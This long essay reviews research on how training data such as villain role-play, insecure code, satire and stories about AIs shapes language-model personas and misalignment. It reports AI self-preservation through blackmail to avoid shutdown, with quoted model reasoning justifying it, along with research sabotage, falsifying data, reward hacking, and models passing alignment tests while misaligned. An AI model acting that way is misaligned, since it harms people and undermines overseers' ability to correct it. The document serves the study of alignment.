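An experiment with harmful text in general comes closer to varying the author's attitude. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Jiao and colleagues report early results from 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. They took 10 million documents, half harmful and half benign, and inserted a short moral reflection into each. In a harmful document, the reflection explains what is wrong and why, citing a written list of values. In a benign one, it notes what the text does well or that there is nothing to object to. The reflections are in the first person and follow the same marker that introduces the assistant's replies in a chat, so that the model learns them as the assistant's own views.

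The researchers then tried to trick the models into answering harmful requests. Attacks on the model trained with reflections succeeded 1.7 percent of the time on average, 63 percent less often than attacks on a model trained on the same documents without the reflections. Removing the harmful documents did not make a model safer. Training on harmful text therefore seems potentially useful if a clear objection accompanies it.

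The model also applied values that post-training had not covered. Minder and colleagues removed from the post-training data every example that cited a particular value, then asked questions where that value was relevant. The model with reflections still cited it in 4 to 41 percent of answers, depending on the value, while a model without reflections never did.

However, when post-training used a different marker for the assistant's replies from the one in pretraining, the model with reflections was no safer than the one without. The condemnation seems to have become attached to a particular speaker, and it helped only when later training used that speaker again. This fits the persona selection model, and it suggests that authors' attitudes may not improve an assistant automatically. For example, a model might learn a good deal about Swift from his contempt for the planner's scheme without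 any change in how the assistant behaves.

The experiment also does not establish whether the condemnation itself caused the effect. Minder and colleagues did not compare it with reflections that approved of the harmful text, and practice at moral reasoning in the assistant's voice might have helped regardless of which document it followed. The reflections are also explicit and separate from the text they judge, whereas a satirist's objection is implicit in the narrator's own words. The tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it has adopted a narrator's outlook.

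### Could good examples backfire?

Some alignment researchers worry that a capable model could learn the wrong lesson from invented documents about good AIs. Such documents have a recognisable style, and nothing else in the training data refers to the events in them, so a model could work out where they came from. It might conclude that its developers had distrusted it and fabricated part of its picture of the world. It could then imitate the hero of *The Matrix*, who discovers that his world is an illusion and rebels against the machines that built it. An assistant that took on this role would be more likely to deceive its developers than one never trained on the documents.

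The argument is speculative, but parts of it have some support. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can learn to absorb documents differently depending on how reliable similar ones have been. But Slocum and colleagues found that changing the supposed source of a false claim made no difference to whether a model adopted it. Neither study settles the matter, because both involved far less text than the 11 billion tokens of invented documents used in *Alignment Pretraining*, and neither tested how a model regards its developers.

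Defenders of the method also reply that the documents come too early for a model to rebel against them. A model in pretraining has no settled view of itself, and by the time it could reason about its own training, the documents would already have given post-training a good starting point. Tice and colleagues think a good start matters because a model that acquires bad goals early might later pretend to have good ones to keep the bad ones. But if early traits are that persistent, a suspicious character acquired in pretraining would also be hard to remove. Ordinary post-training also shapes a model without its agreement, and it is not obvious why a model would resent invented documents more.

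A more immediate concern is that the documents might improve a model's answers without improving its motives. The right answers to the questions in *Alignment Pretraining* are easy to spot. When Tice and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time, and when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would, it chose that action 99 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that the questions measure misalignment, but it also means a capable model with bad aims could easily pass the test. Their own models are probably too small to deceive deliberately in this way, but developers of larger models would need tests in which the good answer is less obvious and the bad one gives the model a real advantage.

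The simplest protection against the *Matrix* problem is for developers to state in the training data that the stories are invented and explain why they wrote them. People on both sides of the argument support this. It would remove the deception that a model might resent, but it might also make the stories less effective if a model learns less about how AIs behave from text it treats as fiction.

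## Fine-tuning on villains, and on bad text with a different frame

The models in those experiments trained mostly on text about characters, but developers can also train a model to speak as a character. In *role-play fine-tuning*, they train a finished assistant further on questions and answers in a particular character's voice, so that people can chat with a film hero or a dead scientist. If the character is a villain, the training rewards the model for stating the villain's surface values, usually without the scenes in which the author condemns those values.

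### Ninety-five characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each on one character from RoleBench, a public collection of role-play data. In one example, a model playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, uses his playful tone to justify something harmful. The training made the models better at their roles, raising their average score for resemblance to the reference answers from 19.6 to 27.3, but it also made them less safe. The original Llama refused 98.5 percent of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test, while the role-playing models refused 74.8 percent on average.

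The models fine-tuned on villains refused the fewest requests. The model for Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5 percent, and the model for Gaston, the bully in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 percent. The models for Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9 and 94 percent.

The average drop is weak evidence about the effect of villainy, because earlier research had shown that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The gap between characters is better evidence, but Zhao and colleagues classed the characters as good or bad by their general personalities and did not measure how villainous each one was. The size of the effect also depends on the model. After training on a smaller set of ten characters, Llama refused 76.4 percent of the AdvBench requests on average, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B 88.2 percent and Google's Gemma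 2 9B 93.1 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the training answers that caused the harm. They gave the original model a prompt describing the character, then a second prompt that added unsafe instructions. They flagged a training answer as harmful if the second prompt raised its probability more than the first did. They flagged about 41 percent of Gaston's answers and 20 percent of Hawking's. Gaston's flagged answers were more abrasive and exaggerated than his others, so the method picked out a manner of speaking as well as dangerous information.

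They then retrained the models with a penalty for drifting away from the original model on the flagged answers. In the Llama models, refusals rose from 76.4 to 92.5 percent, and role-playing got only slightly worse. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen answers raised refusals to 87.3 percent, so most of the improvement came from the penalty itself and the rest from applying it to the flagged answers.

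These results are only loosely connected to the worry about fiction. A model that complies with a harmful request is not necessarily malicious, and a model playing Freddy Krueger would be inaccurate if it refused to discuss violence. Zhao and colleagues built each model to play its character. They did not test whether an ordinary assistant picks up some of Krueger's outlook when nobody has asked it to play him.

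### An assistant with an evil character

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by giving the assistant itself a bad character. Su and colleagues took users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance from Wang and colleagues' research on emergent misalignment. For each field, they had GPT-5 write 6,000 answers as an evil assistant, 6,000 as a flatterer and 6,000 as an assistant that confidently made up facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on these answers and compared the resulting models with ones trained on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice.

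Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for clear intent to harm or control people, or for promoting illegal or unethical acts. It did not count answers that were merely wrong or rude. The models trained on evil answers scored far higher than those trained on incorrect advice, which scored close to zero. Training on incorrect advice also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test, while training on evil answers hardly changed them. Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes mainly from learning a character rather than mistakes.

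The design makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. GPT-5 had instructions to "demonstrate overt malice", and the scoring measured little else. A model trained on overt malice only had to keep the same manner on new subjects, whereas a model trained on bad car advice had to become malicious without any stated malice in its training data. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, so the near-zero scores here may be due as much to smaller models and a stricter judge as to the data.

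The experiment shows that a character trained on one subject can spread to others without damaging what the model knows. In fields outside the training data, the evil character came through less strongly, with substantially lower scores than flattery and confident invention. This may be because the models' earlier safety training made them resist open malice more than milder vices. If so, an assistant might pick up a character such as Swift's planner, who is courteous and believes he is doing good, more easily than Iago.

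Neither study's training data includes an author's disapproval of the character. The makers of *A Nightmare on Elm Street* present Krueger as a monster, but the fine-tuning data consists only of requests and his replies. GPT-5's evil assistant has no story around it. The studies show what happens when a model is trained on a villain's words as the assistant's replies, without any critique. This is roughly the case in which a model is most likely to absorb the surface values, and the studies don't show what would happen if the critique were included.

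### Does the model believe its lines?

A model can play a villain convincingly while representing the world as it did before. Sturgeon and colleagues tested how deep a character goes, using a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. They showed the model 800 true and 800 false statements and recorded its activity, a list of numbers *h*, at the end of each one. They then found weights *w* and an offset *b* that make the score

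*w* · *h* + *b*

high for true statements and low for false ones. Finally, they rescaled the scores so that the average false statement was at 0 and the average true one at 1. If training raises a false statement's score by 0.3, the model has moved almost a third of the way towards representing it as true, whatever it writes in its answers.

Their main experiment used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, Claude wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed. Darwin's included the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Claude also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

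The researchers compared three kinds of training. Ordinary character fine-tuning used 300 questions with answers in character. Open Character Training is more thorough and starts from a written description of the character's outlook. The third kind used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment. The researchers also tested behaviour in two ways. First, they inserted a false claim as the model's own answer and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows how far false statements rose on the probe's scale, and how often the models defended the claims or reasoned from them.

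| Training | Rise on probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Defended, Llama | Used in reasoning, Llama | Rise on probe, Qwen 3 8B | Defended, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% | +0.04 | 17% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% | +0.09 | 42% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% | +0.15 | 43% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama answered questions about its identity in character 98 percent of the time, but its representation of the outdated claims hardly changed, and it abandoned most of them at the first challenge. It often stayed in character while doing so, as an actor playing Darwin might concede a point about physics in Darwin's voice. The model defended claims that were both true and known in the character's time 65 percent of the time.

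Open Character Training had a deeper effect. After it, Llama defended most of the outdated claims and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Emergent misalignment had the largest effect on the probe, especially for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people who committed them. Yet the same Llama model gave misaligned answers to only 6 percent of ordinary open-ended questions. A model can therefore give few misaligned answers even when what it represents as true has changed considerably.

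The three rows are not quite comparable. Sturgeon and colleagues tested the characters on outdated beliefs and the misaligned models on a different set of statements, and the +0.28 figure covers only the two categories in which the probe moved most. The amount of training also differed, although they found the same ordering when they gave a character model as many examples as the misaligned one. But they also measured how far fine-tuning turned the direction in a model's activity that separates truth from falsehood. In Llama, Open Character Training turned it further than emergent misalignment did, so ranking the methods by depth on a single scale is too simple.

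A more important difference is that the researchers still gave the character models a prompt telling them whom to play during testing. The results therefore show how fully a model takes on Darwin's outlook when prompted to play him, but not how much of that outlook it would carry into an ordinary conversation, which is what matters for fiction in training data. An emergently misaligned model, by contrast, misbehaves without a prompt assigning it a role.

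Probe scores may partly reflect how plausible a statement sounds, and many outdated beliefs sound plausible. The probe's scores were still modestly useful for predicting behaviour. Llama defended about 7 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those that scored one standard deviation above it.

Historical figures such as Darwin are also very different from fictional villains such as Iago. A historical figure who believes in the aether is mistaken about physics, and no author is portraying him in order to condemn the mistake. Sturgeon and colleagues included ten fictional characters in a side experiment, among them the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the wizard Saruman. But the statements for these characters were facts about their fictional worlds, such as that the Force binds the galaxy together, so a model could learn to accept them all without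 becoming more willing to betray a friend.

Asking a misaligned model about itself can't replace examining its internals. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of narrow bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A model that had absorbed a villain's values might also describe itself as aligned.

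Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model has already learned, while emergent misalignment changes the model's own outlook. The difference may arise partly because the character data included a prompt naming the character, so the model could attribute Darwin's opinions to Darwin. The bad medical advice came with no indication that it was anyone's but the assistant's.

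### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues tested more directly whether a model learns different things from the same words in different frames. They discovered emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, and they also trained control models on the same flawed code in conversations where the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The control models did not become misaligned in the standard tests.

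This is a clear result against the surface hypothesis, which predicts that frames should make little difference. The persona selection model explains it well. Suppose that before training, a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the assistant being helpful and 0.01 to its being malicious. A user asks for ordinary code, and the training example contains a hidden security flaw. Say that a helpful assistant would write such code with probability 0.02, by accident, and a malicious one with probability 0.5. The new probability that the assistant is malicious is

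(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.005 / 0.0248 ≈ 0.20

A second example would raise the probability to about 0.86. But if the user asks for flawed code to show to students, a helpful assistant would be as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the example isn't evidence for either and the probability stays at 0.01. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same answer can provide different evidence about the speaker when the frame changes.

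The paper's referees at *Nature* disagreed about this result. In the *Peer Review File*, one called it striking and took it as evidence that fine-tuning in some sense infers the motives behind an output and then strengthens them. Another thought that Betley and colleagues were treating the model too much like a person, and suggested that the teaching requests might simply be strong, harmless cues that override the effect of the code without the model perceiving any deceit. In reply, Betley and colleagues pointed to other research, including the discovery of latents for a toxic persona and sarcastic advice. That research supports the general idea of personas, but it does not explain why the teaching requests worked.

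The two referees' explanations lead to different predictions. If the model had inferred an innocent motive, it would have no hidden misalignment. If the teaching requests were only a strong cue, the misalignment might remain and appear under the right conditions. Later experiments on a closely related method have mostly supported the second prediction.

### Inoculation prompting

In *inoculation prompting*, developers put an instruction before the training examples that asks for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn, then remove it when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this with a harmless case, rewriting the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when it trained on these answers without such an instruction. When each example began with "You always speak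 in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

The same method works when only some of the examples have the unwanted trait. After training on an even mix of Spanish and French answers, the model used Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When Tan and colleagues put the instruction before only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

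They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment with the single sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It nearly eliminated the broad misalignment that insecure code had caused, though the models still wrote insecure code. It worked about as well for examples of reward hacking.

The instruction even worked on a third dataset, in which the assistant expresses unpopular but harmless tastes, such as "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". Training on these answers also makes a model somewhat misaligned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model interprets the strange answers as malicious, and that the instruction accounts for the apparent malice. If they are right, a model can infer the wrong attitude from odd but innocent text, which is a risk for comic writing as well as for satire.

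The instruction has to describe the behaviour. One that mentioned subtle errors in the assistant's code prevented the misalignment, while a very similar one that didn't mention the errors had no effect. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four more settings, including code that passes only the tests it is given. It found that the instructions that brought out the bad behaviour most strongly before training worked best.

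This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation that a model learns less from unsurprising text. If a model already gives an answer probability *p*, the training loss for that answer is −ln *p*. In a simple choice between a few answers, the push towards that answer is proportional to 1 − *p*. An ordinary assistant might give a malicious answer a probability of 0.01, so 1 − *p* would be 0.99. With an instruction to be malicious, the probability might start at 0.9, so 1 − *p* would be only 0.1. Training would then put little pressure on the assistant to change how it behaves in general.

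How surprising a training answer is depends on what the model has already learned about the speaker. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that it speaks German when its prompt calls it Alice and Spanish when its prompt calls it Bob. They then trained it further on German answers. When they used an ordinary prompt in this second stage, the model began answering in German as Bob too. When they used "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob, because it had already learned that Alice speaks German. Without the first stage, the same prompt did not stop the German from spreading.

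The experiment suggests that putting "By Jonathan Swift" at the top of a pamphlet could make its cruelty predictable to a model that has already learned about Swift, so the model would learn less from it about people in general. An unknown blogger's name would not help. This kind of protection is uneven, though. In a similar test with capital letters instead of German, "You are Alice" worked much less well than a direct instruction, and Tan and colleagues could not establish why.

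### The frame contains the behaviour but does not remove it

Inoculated models behave well in ordinary conversations, but the bad behaviour returns easily. Tan and colleagues could bring it out of models trained on insecure code with a prompt such as "You are evil" and, to some degree, with "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code". They found the same weakness in the models trained on code for teaching. When given the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", these models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none.

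*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in GPT-4.1, partly correcting the original research, which Betley had led. The control models had looked safe because the standard questions did not resemble the training data. When the researchers added cues from the training prompts, the models trained on code for teaching became significantly misaligned. Inoculated models did too, even when the new prompt only resembled the old one in form or said the opposite.

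*Conditional misalignment* reports that the effect is weaker, but still present, when a model trains on answers it generated itself or on answers that include reasoning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that 12 to 32 percent of answers were misaligned when a user typed the English label that had served as the inoculation. Replacing the label with a specially trained token reduced this to at most 8 percent, though in one of the three models the method also weakened a trait the researchers wanted to keep.

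A frame of this kind seems to depend more on its wording than on its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an experiment that put an invented marker into the prompts for bad examples. Negating the prompt or replacing the marker with English synonyms often still brought back the bad behaviour, although the results varied widely between training runs. But wording isn't the only factor. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to revive the behaviour are those that put the model in an internal state similar to the one the original instruction produced, and that this similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

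Tan and colleagues found a case where the attitude in a prompt made little difference. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25 percent of the time, up from about 10 percent. Placing an instruction about loving owls before the lists during training prevented this increase. An instruction about hating owls also prevented it, but one about loving birds, which didn't mention owls, did not.

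Models can also tie bad behavior to a context that nobody intended as a frame. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of them for poisoned fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations also seemed almost perfectly aligned, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. But a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time when asked to format them like Python code.

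These results are another reason to expect that any harm from satire will appear mainly on questions that resemble the satire. A standard safety test could therefore miss the harm. To detect it, an evaluator would have to ask questions that share the satire's subject or style but invite a serious answer.

### How far a prompt resembles irony

These experiments come closest to a controlled test of irony because they keep the bad text the same and change how a model should interpret it. They show that a frame can stop a model from adopting the text's surface values in its ordinary behaviour, but they do not show a model absorbing a critique. None of the frames expresses disapproval. The teaching request gives the code an innocent purpose, and the inoculation prompt only describes the assistant as evil. The inoculated models also did not become more careful about security than before. The frame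 helped mainly by limiting what they learned.

The order of the text also matters. A prompt comes before the answer it explains, so it can make the answer less surprising. A model that predicts text from left to right cannot use a later scene to predict an earlier one. If surprise drives the learning, Desdemona's death in the last act does not weaken what the model learns from Iago's speeches in the first. The speaker labels might, because Iago's name comes before each of his lines. On a page of quotations, the name usually follows the speech, which would be too late to have this effect. Likewise, an author's note disowning the narrator should have more effect at the beginning of a satire than at the end, unless the model has learned from other texts to expect such a note.

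Swift's frame is also implicit. A model reading *A Modest Proposal* has to infer the frame from the narrator's own sentences, which it is also learning to produce. Tan and colleagues' instruction explicitly states what is wrong with the answers, and a nearly identical instruction without that statement did not work. Fine-tuning typically trains the model only on the assistant's answers, so the frame in the prompt stays separate from the bad text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the cruelty and the clues to the irony in the same way.

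An inferred frame may even have the opposite effect. GPT-4o seemed to treat Wang and colleagues' obviously bad advice as a kind of joke, but it became misaligned anyway. When a prompt supplies the frame, it attributes the bad answers to something outside the assistant, and that explanation is gone once the prompt is removed. When the model infers sarcasm from the answers themselves, the sarcasm is a trait of the speaker, which here is the assistant. In a pamphlet, the speaker would be Swift or his planner, and the model might learn nothing about the assistant from either of them.

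Researchers could test these differences one at a time by training identical models on the same satirical advice with an explicit note before it, a note after it, or no note. They could then question each model both in plain language and in the style of the satire. If Tan and colleagues' explanation is correct, the model trained with the note first should show the least of the narrator's values in plain conversation, though some might still appear when the question sounds like Swift.

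## The case of Claude, blackmail and science fiction

During tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 repeatedly blackmailed an invented executive to avoid being shut down. A year later, after releasing the model, Anthropic traced the blackmail to what the model had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic described the first test when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model had access to emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that the model chose blackmail in 84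 percent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

A larger study then put 16 models from several companies in a similar position. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, each model had to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then found emails showing that the company was adopting a "global perspective" and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The scenario also ruled out milder responses, for instance by making the other decision-makers unavailable.

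All 16 models attempted blackmail at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and to their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

These figures come from a test designed to elicit blackmail, so they don't estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, where the researchers had seen no such behaviour. The test scenario also reads like the opening of a thriller. It introduces a secret affair and a deadline early on, and an experienced reader expects a character to use them.

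### Anthropic's diagnosis

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Another part of post-training, such as training for capabilities, might have had a bad side effect. Or safety training might never have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

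Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data was ordinary chats, but in the blackmail tests the model was acting on its own with an email account. They think it took the prompt for the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They write that it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction.

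They tested this first by changing the AI's name. In variants of a different scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The effects of safety training had apparently become attached to one character, as the moral reflections did in Minder and colleagues' experiment. But the result doesn't show what the model falls back on when it isn't playing Claude, which could equally be a rogue computer from a film or a ruthless human employee.

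In their second experiment, they gave a base model Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, and had it write clearly fictional stories about an AI that follows it. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by a small, general set of chats. This model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained only on the chats, although none of the stories were written with blackmail or the other tests in mind. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the larger blackmail study, so their pretraining data could not have covered it.

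Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a related experiment, blackmail kept falling as the researchers increased the amount of text, up to 350 million tokens.

Kutasov and colleagues also wrote roughly 12,000 stories that narrate an AI's reasons and inner state as well as its actions. The AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, many of them with ordinary users. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories also added about 30 million tokens, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra text. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

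Fiction did better here than in *Alignment Pretraining*, perhaps because Anthropic's models are much larger and its stories keep to the AI's own decisions.

The models did not fully adopt the character they had read about. After this training, they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic released. A model can evidently learn a character's values well enough to describe them without fully adopting them, and one would hope the same is true when the character is a villain.

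### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on example conversations. Before that training, the model misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
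| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

For the first set of refusals, Claude generated situations in which the assistant could reach its goal unethically. The researchers kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant declined to do so. Training on these had surprisingly little effect, given how closely the situations resembled the tests.

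The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still declined, but it was more likely to discuss why. In one of the original conversations, an AI that inspects damaged fishing boats considers sabotaging a careless rival system. It refuses, but most of its answer is about the evidence and its goals. In one of the improved conversations, an AI has the chance to falsify performance data. It works through its obligations, agrees that the measure is unfair and decides to object through proper channels.

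In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, responsible for a power grid's security, asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests how they might do so. In the last step of preparing this data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

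The model trained on the advice data also did better in a broader set of automated tests than the models trained on imitations of the blackmail scenario. Anthropic had trained the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such imitations. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The most interesting comparison for fiction is between the two sets of refusals. The assistant refused in both, but the set with better reasons had a much larger effect. If this also holds for bad reasons, a villain's monologue, such as one of Iago's, could be more harmful than a scene that only shows the crime, because a monologue consists mostly of reasons. Nobody has tested this, and in Anthropic's data the reasons came in the assistant's own replies, where a model seems most likely to adopt them.

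Tan and colleagues explain inoculation prompting by suggesting that a model learns less from text it already expects. Another result fits this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues reversed the technique by placing an instruction to stop at nothing before examples of good behaviour. This reduced misbehaviour further, presumably because a good answer is more surprising after such an instruction.

### Does the cure reveal the cause?

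Good stories could reduce blackmail regardless of what caused it. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that telling GPT-4.1 to take the role of a "principal" cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 11 percent in a version of the affair scenario. That drop does not show that a shortage of principals in the training data caused the blackmail.

In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026), Simon Lermen offers two other explanations that fit Anthropic's results. The model may have learned from stories about human blackmailers and cast itself as a disgruntled employee, with the affair as an obvious plot device. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, which made blackmail attractive. In either case, training on many stories about virtuous AIs could have overwhelmed the original cause.

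The success of the good AI stories is only weak evidence that science fiction, rather than stories about human blackmail, was to blame. Suppose the good AI stories would have helped with probability 0.9 if science fiction was to blame, and with probability 0.7 if stories about human blackmail were. The observed improvement then multiplies the odds in favour of science fiction by only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to see why the second would be very low.

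Anthropic has better evidence that reinforcement learning was not responsible. The models that blackmailed in more than 60 percent of runs had received only pretraining and a little general chat training, with no reinforcement learning of their own. Blackmail also did not increase during the reinforcement learning that the researchers tested. This makes pretraining the most likely source, but the evidence is not conclusive. The chat examples came from a production training run, and the later reinforcement learning focused on harmlessness, so it could not show how training for capabilities affects blackmail.

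Research on emotions inside Claude somewhat supports the idea that the model was drawing on stories about people. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. The rate rose when researchers turned up an internal pattern for "desperate" and fell when they turned up one for "calm". The "desperate" pattern first became active as the model read other characters' emails, and later came to represent the model's own situation. A model could learn how desperate characters behave from almost any novel, including one without robots.

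To show that science fiction caused the blackmail, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without stories about rogue AIs, and no one has done this with Claude. They could also compare stories about good AIs with stories about honest office workers. Kutasov and colleagues compared their first set of stories only with no stories. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to the first experiment with its filtered model, but that model's training data lacked nearly all writing about AI, not just stories about rogue AIs.

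Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why their methods work. They tested the methods mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies' models may respond differently. They don't expect stories and advice to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

### Conduct learned despite the warning

Most well-known stories about rogue AIs are warnings. The *Terminator* films, for example, clearly present Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity, as a villain. If Anthropic is right about science fiction, Claude learned the machines' conduct from works that condemn it, which seems to support the surface hypothesis.

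The blackmail could also be consistent with the stance hypothesis, since a model can learn that a story is a warning and still use it to predict what the machine does next. Such stories usually condemn the machine only after its plan has done damage, and the test ended long before that point, with an email to the executive.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they could still tell that blackmail was wrong. Grok 3 Beta, a model from xAI, called it "risky and unethical" before deciding that it might be the most effective course. A Claude model described the plan as "an ethical gray area", admitted that it could count as blackmail, and carried on because being shut down would end its ability to serve American interests. These models acted as the story's character would, even though they could recognise, as a reader would, that the act was wrong. They may have learned that blackmail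 is wrong from something other than science fiction.

Some stories also take the machine's side. *Ex Machina* gives its audience good reasons to want the android to escape from the man who built her, even though she leaves another man locked up to die. A model that absorbed the film's attitude as well as the android's actions might be no safer. Anyone testing the diagnosis would therefore have to sort stories by what the author seems to think of the AI as well as by what the AI does.

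Anthropic's rules for writing documents about the constitution treat an AI's conduct in a document as a greater risk than criticism of the constitution. They allow criticism and ask for a range of tones. But anything that Claude or another real AI says in a document must agree with the constitution, because a model might otherwise learn to behave like the bad examples. Even a carefully written cautionary tale about Claude would break this rule, however strongly it condemned what Claude did. The rule is a precaution, not a research finding, but it shows that Anthropic does not rely on a model to adopt the author's judgment.

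### The dispute over blaming science fiction

The public claim was stronger than the research behind it. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that science fiction was the most likely source of the model's expectations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter article for general readers, traces the behaviour to the pretrained model and doesn't mention science fiction. But on social media, Anthropic said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

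That sentence led to headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) was more careful than its title, calling the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete. It also wrongly reported that Anthropic had fixed the problem with stories in which AIs face similar traps and choose well. The stories were not about such traps, and the most efficient training data was advice to users.

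Lermen objects that Anthropic presented a guess as a result. He accepts that models learn characters from pretraining and that this may cause some current misbehaviour. But he disputes the narrower claim about text portraying evil AIs, and points out that the ethical advice worked better than the stories. The researchers tested the two methods on models with very different starting rates, 22 percent and 65 percent, so the results are hard to compare directly.

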